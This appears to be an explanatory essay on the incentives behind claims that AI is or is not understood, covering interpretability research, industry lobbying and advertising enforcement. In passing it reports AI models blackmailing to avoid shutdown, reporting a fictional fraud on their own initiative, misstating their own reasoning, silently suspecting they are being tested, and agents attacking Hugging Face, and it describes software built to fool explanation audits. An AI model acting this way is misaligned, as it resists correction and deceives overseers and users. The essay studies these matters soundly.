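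Some journalists connected this with the idea that AI models are black boxes. Salvaggio replies that the testers had written a story with two possible endings, blackmail or shutdown, and that the model continued the story. In another test, researchers gave Claude access to email and told it to "act boldly" in service of its values, and it reported a fictional fraud to the government and the press. He thinks this was also the kind of text the prompt was likely to produce.

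Salvaggio's larger point is about the choices companies make. They select the training data and set the criteria for judging it. They also write the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually don't see, and alter text on its way into and out of the model. A company could publish all of this without any progress in interpretability. His best example is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk promised would be a "maximum truth-seeking AI". Salvaggio traces its distinctive character to a line in the system prompt telling it to provide "truthful and based insights". A company that hides such a line is being secretive, even if the network itself is opaque.

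Salvaggio accepts that nobody can explain a model's internal workings, and he says Amodei's admission was accurate in context. He objects that the black box story creates a useful confusion about what people can and cannot know. The blog post *When the "Black Box Problem" Becomes the Default Message* reports that the sociologist Alondra Nelson made a similar argument in a 2026 lecture. She said that companies seem to blur what is unknowable with what they know and withhold, such as unpublished research, monitoring logs and the results of attacks by their own testers.

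The distinction is sound, and it would matter even if every developer were honest about internal computations. The evidence that companies blur it on purpose is weaker. Salvaggio could criticise the blackmail test only because Anthropic had published the set-up. Anthropic later tested other developers' models, found similar behaviour, and called the set-up of one experiment "extremely contrived" (Fortune, 2025).

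### Do models repeat what is most frequent?

Salvaggio himself overstates what he knows at one point. He writes that nobody knows how neural networks process all the mathematics, but that what "appears most often in the dataset happens most often in the model's text". If that were right, anyone with the training data could predict a model's answers by counting, and the unexplained computations would hardly matter.

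A model that worked by counting would calculate

$$p(\text{word} \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{\text{times the word follows the prompt in the data}}{\text{times the prompt appears in the data}}$$

For a prompt that never appears in the data, this ratio is zero divided by zero. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}$ possible 20-token prompts. Most are gibberish, but even sensible prompts of that length are usually new. A model therefore has to generalise from text that resembles the prompt, and frequency alone does not determine which resemblances matter.

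Frequency does have a strong influence, though. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that language models would do worse when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text, even in tasks where probability should make no difference. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages that were probable sentences and 13% of those that were improbable strings of words, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). OpenAI's later model o1 decoded 47% of the least probable messages and 92% of the most probable, as *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports. These results partly support Salvaggio, but a model that only produced the most common text could not have decoded almost half of the least probable messages, as o1 did.

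The blackmail test has since provided a more direct check. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) says that the researchers did not know at first whether the behaviour came from the original training on text or from the later training as an assistant. They now think that the original training was largely responsible and that the later training failed to correct it. The Next Web (2026) quotes their belief that the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". This is close to Salvaggio's explanation, but it is a hypothesis. In October 2026, Silicon Canals had to correct an article that presented it as proven.

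Frequency explains much less about how the researchers changed the behaviour. They first trained a model on examples in which an AI resisted temptations very like those in their tests, and the model's rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the responses to include reasoning about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. They then got the same improvement from a different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. This set had only 3 million tokens, about one twenty-eighth as many as the earlier set, so counting words would not have predicted the result.

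The researchers learned this by varying the training and measuring the results, without deciphering the model's weights. So within about a year, ordinary experiments could address part of what had seemed impenetrable in May 2025. Researchers still don't understand well why advice about other people's dilemmas changes what a model does in its own.

### People without a product, and the cost of candour

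Claims that AI is poorly understood do not seem to be only a sales technique, since people with nothing to sell make them too. Campolo and Crawford themselves quote Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who said in 2018 that deep learning was "still a kind of magic". Even at Google, which does sell AI, François Chollet complained of "folklore and magic spells" and Ali Rahimi of alchemy, and both meant this as criticism of their field.

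More recent academic work agrees. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) describes black box opacity as specific to machine learning, and *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) calls opacity intrinsic to these systems and "not merely a product of secrecy". The 2026 paper overstates its case when it adds that predictions are non-reproducible, since a developer who fixes the random choices can usually get the same answer again. Academics have their own incentives, but few of them sell chatbots.

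Their agreement supports only the claim about internal computations, not a plea of ignorance about training data or test results.

Opacity also costs developers sales. Amodei writes that it keeps AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses. It can be a legal barrier in mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. A chief executive who draws attention to this gives customers in these fields a reason to delay buying.

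Publishing alarming test results can damage a company's reputation. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes the reaction to Anthropic's 120-page report on Claude Opus 4. Headlines said the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail", and some people on social media said the results made users distrust both the model and the company. Goldman worries that other developers will respond by disclosing less. She notes that Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late and that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one, but neither was a reaction to the backlash, which came later.

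Frightening results can also work as advertising. Salvaggio cites the journalism site Nieman Lab's suggestion that Anthropic may have shared the whistleblowing example to make its model look more capable. Nobody seems to have measured whether reports of such results win more customers than they lose, so they are weaker evidence of honesty than a statement that clearly hurts the company making it.

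Holding back a finished product is more clearly expensive. If a developer shelved a model because it failed the company's own safety tests, that would be good evidence that the company took the results seriously, but not that it understood little about the model, since its own tests found the problem.

### Campaigners for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No." The case for a halt is easier to make if nobody can tell what an AI system will do, and a frightening message can attract readers, donations and influence.

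Some of what they say works against those interests. They recall urging a large foundation, a decade ago, to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way to. That money would have gone mainly to other people, because they thought interpretability research was much easier for outsiders to expand than their own work.

They also praise a result that weakens their case. In late 2024, researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, investigated why a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, ranked 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. Some of the most active parts of the network usually responded to dates, the attacks of 11 September or Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model gave the correct answer. Yudkowsky writes that he applauded, but that a similar fault in a five-line program would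 have been trivial to fix.

The page contains several striking figures, none of which Yudkowsky and Soares calculated:

| What the figure describes | Figure | How they describe its basis |
|---|---|---|
| People working on interpretability, relative to those making AI more capable (early 2025) | about 0.1% | "we would guess" |
| Funding for interpretability, on the same comparison | about 0.01% | "we would guess" |
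| How far interpretability has come, relative to what the big problems require | 1/50 to 1/5,000 | "we would guess" |
| Understanding of AI, relative to what engineers knew about the chess program Deep Blue | under 1/1,000 | "not a calculated figure" |

The first two figures could in principle be checked by counting staff and budgets. Together they imply that interpretability gets a tenth as much money per person, which is plausible because training large models is expensive. The third spans a factor of 100. The last would be hard to calculate, because nobody has defined a thousandth of an engineer's understanding. It expresses a strong opinion, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they stand by it. Repeating these numbers without their caveats would overstate what anyone knows about the field, as would repeating Amodei's bet that interpretability will reliably diagnose problems in advanced models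 within five to ten years without its caveats.

Academic work on catastrophic risk can have a similar weakness. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims, often unsupported, and speculative calculations. This was a narrative review, so its findings depend a good deal on the reviewers' judgement.

Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that AI systems are opaque, that alone does not show that development should halt. Someone could accept their claims about internal computations and still think, like Altman, that knowledge of behaviour is enough, or hope, like Amodei, that research will catch up in time. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that interpretability can catch up at its current pace, because each generation of models is much more complex than the last. They also say that being able to read a system's internal workings would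 not automatically let anyone change it as they wish.

### When critics advertise what they attack

A critic can help a seller by taking the seller's claims at face value. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this "criti-hype", which *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) defines as criticism that "both needs and feeds on hype". For instance, someone who warns that a chatbot will manipulate whole nations assumes that it is extraordinarily persuasive.

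*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) applies the idea to emotion AI, software that supposedly detects what people feel. Campaigners who object only to its most dramatic uses may leave people unprotected when employers use it in hiring, and they reinforce the makers' claim that it can assess emotions. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation until campaigners drew attention to harm the software was already doing. UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* applies Vinsel's term to media coverage that repeated an open letter's dramatic claims about AI without questioning them.

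Saying that nobody understands an AI system can also help to sell it. The claim may hurt sales by implying that the system is unreliable, but it may also make the system more impressive by suggesting an intelligence beyond human comprehension. A campaigner who describes a particular failure and says what remains unexplained about it is less likely to help the seller.

But a warning can make a product sound impressive and still be correct. When Altman was asked in Geneva what harm AI might do first, he said cybersecurity "could be quite a problem". Two years later, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, though at the time a sceptic might reasonably have taken his answer as a boast about how powerful his products would be.

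## Who gains from saying that AI is already understood

An investor can use the claim that experts already understand AI systems to argue against new rules, and a software company can use it to win customers who need explanations. Critics who think the technology is overrated make their own version of the claim when they say that language models merely predict the next word.

### The letter that declared the problem solved

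The clearest documented case is a letter that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) sent to President Biden in 2023. Biden had signed an executive order at the end of October with a plan for testing and approval guidelines for AI models, and the firm wrote within days to object. It acknowledged that advocates of safety rules often mention the "black box" nature of AI models but said, without naming any specific advancements, that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" (quoted on the web page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

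The firm wanted governments to leave open models alone. Developers of these models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum that December, Casado, a partner at the firm, argued that "thousands, if not millions, of eyes" search open-source software for flaws, which makes overbearing regulation unnecessary. He then restated the claim about black boxes, saying that the AI industry had "now solved this problem".

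Casado's safety argument depended on that claim. Programmers find flaws in open-source software by reading the code, but nobody can read a file of several billion weights and see what the model will do. If the black box problem is unsolved, publishing the weights does not allow the kind of inspection he described. Outsiders can still run experiments on an open model, which is useful but much slower. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain*, a 2026 article by Semgrep, which sells security tools, warns that there is still no reliable way to tell whether someone has planted a backdoor in a model. It also notes that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model.

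Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, which would find it harder to compete if rules made open models scarce. According to Press Herald, the signatories of its letter included Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral, Amjad Masad of Replit and Tobi Lütke of Shopify. Mistral publishes open models, and Andreessen Horowitz led a large investment in it the month after the letter. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, also signed. Meta gave away its models' weights too.

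Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, on the other side, had interests as well. Critics of the executive order suspected that they welcomed regulation because it would protect their lead. In an interview for Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, called parts of the order "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to control. This worry was reasonable whether or not anyone understood the models.

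### What happened to the claim

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was not "within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Nanda works for one of the big companies whose influence the firm opposed, but he does not habitually exaggerate how opaque AI is, and he told the interviewer Wiblin that neural networks are "only kind of a black box".

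Later work supports him. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), published more than a year after the letter, set out what the field had yet to solve. Its co-authors included researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the same year, interpretability researchers told the US government in Bau Lab's *AI Action Plan RFI* that "AI systems are black boxes". By December, Nanda's own team had stopped trying to understand models completely and chosen narrower goals, as he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

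Casado conceded, when pressed, that the statement was untrue. John Carmack, a well-known programmer who had signed the letter, said he "hadn't proofread" it and that the claim was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". These admissions embarrassed the people who made them, so they are better evidence than anything the firm's opponents say. Carmack's remark also shows that a well-known person can sign a false claim without lying. He seems to have supported the letter's policy and paid little attention to its science.

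Andreessen Horowitz also sent the claim to a House of Lords committee studying language models. Much of this evidence seems to be adapted from the American text. Casado had told senators about America's "place as a technological beacon", and the extracts in the firm's *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* use the same phrase about the UK. The error may therefore have passed from one document to the next without anyone rechecking it.

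The Lords do not seem to have believed the firm's false claim. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) cites the firm's evidence several times, mostly on competition, and quotes its warning against letting large AI businesses form a "government-protected cartel". But it describes how a model arrives at an answer as a "black box", because nobody can always trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. The committee recommended that regulation should not stifle low-risk open models, and its chair, Tina Stowell, repeated the point in a debate reported in Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI*. The firm got some of what it wanted in Britain, but its claim probably contributed nothing to that.

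Yudkowsky and Soares say that, to the best of their knowledge, neither the firm nor any signatory has corrected the record with either government. They are campaigning for a halt to AI development, so their account needs checking. The wording they quote closely matches Casado's statement to the Senate, and the copy on the Senate's website still contains the sentence, with no warning that he has since conceded the point. The main page for the UK Parliament's inquiry, *Large language models*, shows correspondence up to October 2024, all of it between the committee and the government. It includes no correction from the firm, but the page shows only a selection of documents, so a correction could exist elsewhere.

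### The same policy from the opposite premise

A precautionary rule requires developers to act before anyone has demonstrated a harm, because nobody can yet rule the harm out. Opponents can argue that experts understand the technology well enough to make precaution unnecessary, or that experts understand the danger too poorly to know which rules to write.

In 2023, Martin Casado said that the industry had solved the black box problem, but a year later he asked governments to wait until they understood AI's marginal risks. In *a16z partner Martin Casado*, he wrote that the discussion of those risks still rested on "research questions and hypotheticals" (Casado, 2024). He pointed out that people had called OpenAI's early model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that much more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security threats.

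The two positions are compatible, since one is about a model's internal computations and the other about its effects on the world. But if someone reaches the same policy from both knowledge and ignorance, neither is probably the main reason for it. Casado's main reason seems to have been that regulation would favour large companies and slow innovation, and listeners can weigh that argument without settling how well anyone understands AI.

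His firm has since made a better case for the policy. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue that open models lower prices and that Chinese developers now lead in them. They cite an estimate that switching from closed to open models would have saved consumers $25 billion in 2025, and a US government review that recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them. Other economists can check the estimate, and anyone can read the review. Ramaswamy and Perault still compare open models to software that many people inspect, although they distinguish publishing weights from publishing the code and data behind them. In July 2026 the firm also signed Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which opposes sweeping restrictions.

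### Selling explanations

Customers other than mortgage lenders also need explanations. A hospital may want its doctors to check a diagnosis before acting on it, and a public agency may have to defend a decision in court. A vendor that offers explanations can win these customers from one that does not.

Michael Capps, who runs the software company Howso, told senators in 2023 that people who use black-box models "cannot see why or how the AI makes a prediction" (*Michael Capps statement*). Howso sells an alternative called instance-based learning, which WRAL TechWire's *AI safety is imperative* (2023) describes as providing "transparency, explainability, and attribution". Capps therefore gains from saying both that his competitors' systems are not understood and that his own is.

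His claim is plausible for his own product. Instance-based learning stores past cases and answers a new question from the most similar ones. If such a system predicts that a borrower will default, it can show the records of earlier borrowers that it used to make the prediction, so the explanation describes the real computation. A customer would still need to ask how the system decides which borrowers are similar, because that choice could hide a bias. A language model writing an essay does not look up a handful of stored cases, so a good explanation of a credit score is little evidence that anyone can explain a chatbot.

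### What happens to companies that make false claims

In the United States, ordinary law on deceptive advertising applies to claims about AI. Advertisers need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a company that makes one without evidence breaks the law even if the claim turns out to be true. Overstatement in general is similar, because a claim can go beyond the evidence and still be true. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought the first three cases in the table below, and the attorney general of Texas brought the last.

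| Company | What it claimed | What the authority alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | Its detector was 98% accurate at recognising AI-written text | It was right 53% of the time on general writing | Order against unsupported claims (2025) |
| IntelliVision | Its face recognition had no racial or gender bias and had learned from millions of faces | It lacked evidence on bias, and the training images showed about 100,000 people | Order against misrepresentation (2025) |
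| DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" could stand in for a human one | It had never tested whether the results matched a lawyer's work | $193,000 and a notice to past subscribers (2025) |
| Pieces Technologies | Its summaries of hospital patients' records had fewer than one severe error in 100,000 | The figure was probably inaccurate | Settlement requiring fuller disclosure, with no fine (2024) |

Pieces denied wrongdoing, and companies that settle such cases usually do so without admitting the allegations. By the $3/p$ rule for rare failures, Pieces would need about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe errors to support its claimed error rate with 95% confidence. According to the FTC, Workado's detector worked on academic writing, but the company sold it for all kinds of writing.

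The penalties are small compared with what a successful AI company can earn. Investors have somewhat stronger protection, but the fines for misleading them can also be modest. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined the investment adviser Delphia $225,000 for falsely saying that it used its clients' data to make its AI's predictions smarter. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its own order against Rytr, a tool that could write fake customer reviews, partly because it considered the order a burden on innovation.

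All these cases concern behaviour, training data or whether the product did what the company advertised. None depended on a claim to understand a model's internal computations. Such a claim is usually too vague for a regulator to test. A company takes much less legal risk by speaking vaguely about understanding its technology than by publishing an error rate, so enforcement may push careful companies towards claims that nobody can check.

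### Explanations that reassure without being faithful

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually led to the output. People can find an explanation convincing even when it is not faithful.

Suppose a court uses a model to decide which defendants are risky to release on bail. Of 1,000 defendants, half are in group A and half are in group B, and the model labels everyone in group A risky and everyone in group B safe. In group A, 450 people have been arrested before, compared with 50 in group B. A vendor explains the model with the rule "risky if arrested before". The rule gives the same label as the model for 450 people in each group, so it is 90% accurate as a summary of the model's outputs. But the explanation leaves out group membership, which is the only input the model uses.

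Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani tested how such explanations affect people in *"How do I fool you?"* (2020). They built a bail model that relied on race and gender, then wrote several explanations that all closely matched its outputs. Some mentioned race and gender. Others replaced them with acceptable, correlated factors, such as a defendant's record. They showed the explanations to 47 people with legal training and asked whether they trusted the model. Participants were 9.8 times as likely to trust it when the explanation replaced race and gender with factors they considered relevant.

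The ratio is so large partly because hardly anyone trusted the model when they could see what it used. At most 100% of the other group can have trusted it, so at most about 10% of this group did. The trained people in the experiment could not tell from an explanation alone whether it was faithful. They would have needed to test the model, for instance by changing only a defendant's race. The experiment was small and the decision was hypothetical, so it does not show how often judges or bankers would fall for a misleading explanation.

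A vendor could defeat some of the tools that auditors use. Common explanation methods feed a model many slightly altered versions of a real case and measure how its answers change. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues (2020) noticed that these altered cases often don't resemble real people. They built a program that recognised the altered cases and gave unbiased answers to them, while still discriminating against real people.

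Language models give explanations that misstate their own reasoning without anyone intending it. Claude, for example, said that it had added two numbers by carrying the one when it had not. *If we don't understand AI, how can we build it?* (2026), an article by SignalFire, another venture capital firm, describes a method Anthropic has since developed that does not rely on the model's own account. One program describes the model's internal state in plain English, and a second tries to reconstruct that state from the description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have contained real information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model suspected that it was being tested but never said so.

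Checking the reconstruction is much better than asking whether an explanation sounds right, but a good reconstruction does not prove that every sentence in the description is true. SignalFire concludes that the method is more reliable for suggesting hypotheses than for settling them. A vendor that used the method to promise a customer the true reason for every answer would be overstating what it knew.

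### "It only predicts the next word"

Some of AI's harshest critics also say that we basically know how language models work. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021), describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning". SignalFire quotes LeCun as saying that models "regurgitate approximately whatever they were trained on". People often shorten such arguments to the claim that a chatbot only predicts the next word.

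This correctly describes the first stage of training and the form of the output, and it helps explain why chatbots invent facts. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee noted that language models are built around probability and plausibility instead of accuracy, so they can produce a plausible false sentence as easily as a true one.

But next-word prediction is a description of a task, and many different computations could perform it. The probability of any text can be written as a product of next-word probabilities:

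$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th word, and each factor is the probability of that word given all the words before it. The equation holds for every possible source of text, including a mathematician writing a proof and a monkey hitting keys at random. Producing text one word at a time therefore doesn't limit how clever the process behind each word can be.

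A small model ranked 9.11 above 9.9 until Transluce researchers corrected its answer by suppressing some of its internal activity. The answer changed because the intervention changed what the model was computing. Describing the model as predicting the next word cannot explain the change, because it was doing that both before and after the correction.

The word "only" also leaves out the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, since the highest-rated answer isn't necessarily the most likely continuation of a text from the internet. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also produced their commands one token at a time.

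The phrase is useful to anyone who thinks AI is overrated, because it makes a large investment or an alarming forecast sound foolish. It can also draw attention to other problems. The Lords committee heard from critics who felt that talk of catastrophe distracted people from copyright infringement, bias and unreliable answers. LeCun has a more direct interest now that he has left Meta and founded AMI Labs to look for different architectures. He would gain if investors decided that language models were a dead end, though he held this opinion before he founded the company.

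Gebru had the opposite incentive. She co-led an AI ethics team at Google and left in December 2020 in a dispute over the *Stochastic Parrots* paper. She says Google fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Someone who loses a senior job over an argument is unlikely to have made it as a sales pitch, although that does not make the argument correct.

SignalFire argues that the critics and the developers can both be right, because one group describes a model's architecture and the other describes what the model has learned. This argument does not support the stronger claim that knowing the architecture leaves nothing important to explain.

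The critics' best reply is that they never meant to describe the inside of the network. People readily imagine a mind behind fluent text, so anyone who says that a model understands a question should first rule out simpler explanations, such as the answer having been in the training data. Outsiders can seldom rule that out without access to the data, and developers profit when customers assume that the model understands. Bender has also argued that a system trained only on text has no access to what the words refer to, however well it arranges them.

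The first part of this reply is good advice. Tests such as the cipher experiments show that models rely on familiar text more than their fluency suggests. The reply is less persuasive when researchers have traced a computation and changed the answer by altering it, as they did with 9.11, because they no longer have to guess from the output. Philosophers and linguists still dispute Bender's point about meaning. Even if she is right, her point counts much less against claims about what models can do than against claims that they think or understand.

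## What researchers gain from claiming progress or failure

Investors and campaigners seldom study the inner workings of AI models, so they rely on interpretability researchers. These researchers know the evidence best, but they also need publications, grants and jobs, which can lead them to overstate what a method has achieved or how badly a rival method has failed.

### What the work rewards

Journals, conferences and social media favour striking results, and this distorts the record even when every researcher is honest. Suppose 20 teams test a method that doesn't work, and each has a 5% chance of getting an encouraging result by luck. The chance that at least one team does is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Any team that gets an encouraging result writes a paper and the others move on, so readers don't see the failures.

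Funders look for problems that are serious and tractable. Applicants therefore have an incentive to say that nobody understands AI models, that this is dangerous, and that their own method is starting to work. A researcher can understate what the field knows and overstate what the method does in the same application. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes how hopes rose after interpretability's early successes and "tens of millions of dollars" went into the field.

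When an interpretability team at an AI company reports progress, the company's products look safer, so the company has a reason to publicise good results more than bad ones.

Researchers can also benefit from claiming failure. A paper that debunks a popular method gets attention, and anyone proposing a new method benefits if the old one appears not to work.

### Saliency maps that ignored the network

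A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. If a network labels a photograph "bird" and the map highlights the bird, people tend to conclude that the network based the label on the bird.

Many of these methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the network's output would change if a given pixel changed slightly. For a toy network that computes $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the explanation, as it should.

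Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, checked whether methods in use behaved the same way. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, either layer by layer until all were random or in just one layer. Because a fully randomized network retains nothing from training, its maps should look very different from the originals. In a second test, they retrained a network on images with shuffled labels and compared the maps again.

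The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the network's weights or training data. The methods behaved rather like an edge detector, which outlines objects in a picture without recognising them. Nobody had to cheat for this to go unnoticed, because people had often judged the maps by eye, and the outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of the answer "bird".

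The debunking also needed some correction. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's outcome depends on the task. Its experiments used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this modified test because it highlighted the object that mattered to each network and its maps differed from those of a random network. Failing the original test was therefore a good reason to distrust a method on that task, but it didn't prove the method useless everywhere.

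### Readable features in a network that had learned nothing

The most popular tool for interpreting language models in the past few years has been the sparse autoencoder. Researchers adopted it because single neurons seemed too confusing to study. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding", since many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

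A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this packing. At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, $x$. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of patterns $d_i$, called features, and rewrites the list as a sum of a few of them:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active, which is zero for nearly every feature. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the passages of text where it is most active. A dictionary may have tens of thousands of entries, so they usually have another language model describe each feature. They then score the description by whether a language model can use it to tell where the feature is active.

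Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on models that had learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on the trained model of each size and on three random versions of it, one with the weights it had before training and two with scrambled weights. They also made a control in which the same word produced different random numbers each time it appeared. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 describe and score them.

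The random models scored about as well as the trained ones, and both did much better than the control. The examples suggest that the random models did well because a random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find the word. One feature from an untrained model was active on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. A feature from another was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described this second feature as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something.

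A different measure did separate the models. If a share $p_t$ of a feature's activity falls on token $t$, the entropy of that activity is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3. Entropy stayed low in the random models but rose in the later layers of the trained ones. Only the trained models had features that covered many different words and still matched their descriptions. The autoencoders had found something real in the trained models that the usual score was too crude to show.

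The first version of the paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, went further and suggested that autoencoders offered limited insight into what a model had learned. In the revised version, Heap and colleagues blame the scores and state that they do not claim autoencoders fail. Critics can also overstate their findings honestly, and Heap and colleagues corrected the record themselves. Some researchers had also objected that the finding was not new. A commenter in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* points out that people had been training autoencoders on random models since Anthropic's 2023 paper.

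The choice of scale can flatter a method as well. A common way to judge an autoencoder is to replace part of a model's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts text. If $L$ is the model's normal prediction error, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the error with the reconstruction, and $L_0$ the error when zeros replace the activity, the share recovered is

$$\frac{L_0 - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_0 - L}$$

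If a model's error is 2 normally, 2.5 with an autoencoder's reconstruction of a layer and 12 with that layer filled with zeros, the autoencoder recovers 95% of the lost performance. Filling a layer with zeros damages the model so badly that almost any replacement looks good by comparison. The same autoencoder can accurately be given a high score on this measure and a low one on a stricter measure. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

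### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, some regions of its brain appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The scanner had measured so many tiny regions that some matched by chance. The neuroscientists wanted to show what happens when researchers forget to correct for this.

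*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI research has the same problem, and demonstrates it on a randomly weighted copy of BERT, an early language model. The experiment fed BERT 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its internal activity and whether each review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual significance test, $p < 0.05$, which requires a correlation of only about 0.11 with 300 sentences. Someone who checked 200 unrelated measurements would expect ten to pass by luck. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of checks, so each measurement would have to reach $p < 0.00025$.

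A correction of this kind removes the false correlations, but it doesn't solve the harder problem that a probe can show information is present without showing that the model uses it. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as a review's mood, from a model's internal activity. A probe on the random BERT did better than guessing because positive and negative reviews contain different words, and a random network preserves some of that difference. This result doesn't show that the network works out the mood of a review.

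*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing each finding with what the same method produces on randomised copies of the network. In the usual form of such a test, a researcher runs the method on $m$ copies, counts the number $r$ that score at least as well as the trained network, and calculates

$$p = \frac{r + 1}{m + 1}$$

If none of 19 random copies does as well as the trained network, $p$ is 0.05. For probes, comparing against random copies removed some false discoveries and made many other effects look much smaller. Researchers can also scramble one block of the network to find out where a result arises, or use a copy from partway through training to find out when. Brain scientists can't do this, because nobody can produce a copy of a person's brain with random connections.

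Passing this test is still weak evidence for an explanation, since several incompatible ones may fit a trained network equally well. In a room with two lamps, switching off either one leaves the room lit, so an experimenter who tries them one at a time might decide that neither matters. Neural networks often have similar backup routes. A researcher who finds one set of connections that can produce a behaviour may publish it as *the* explanation without knowing that another set can produce it too. The proposed remedy is to state exactly which questions an explanation is meant to answer and how uncertain it is.

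### A team that published against its own method

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a strong reason to report good news about sparse autoencoders, since it had put a lot of work into them and released a large collection for others to use. But in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on that team reported that the method had performed worse than a simpler one and that they were giving it lower priority.

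They tested it on the practical problem of recognising when a user wants a model to do something harmful. Some requests included a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its rules. One detector was an ordinary probe that could use all of the model's activity at a chosen layer, while others could use only one or a few autoencoder features. Smith and colleagues expected the feature-based detectors to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

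They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with different jailbreaks. The ordinary probe was almost perfect even on the new prompts. Detectors with five or more autoencoder features were close to perfect on familiar prompts but did worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The autoencoders did help the team quickly discover that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets.

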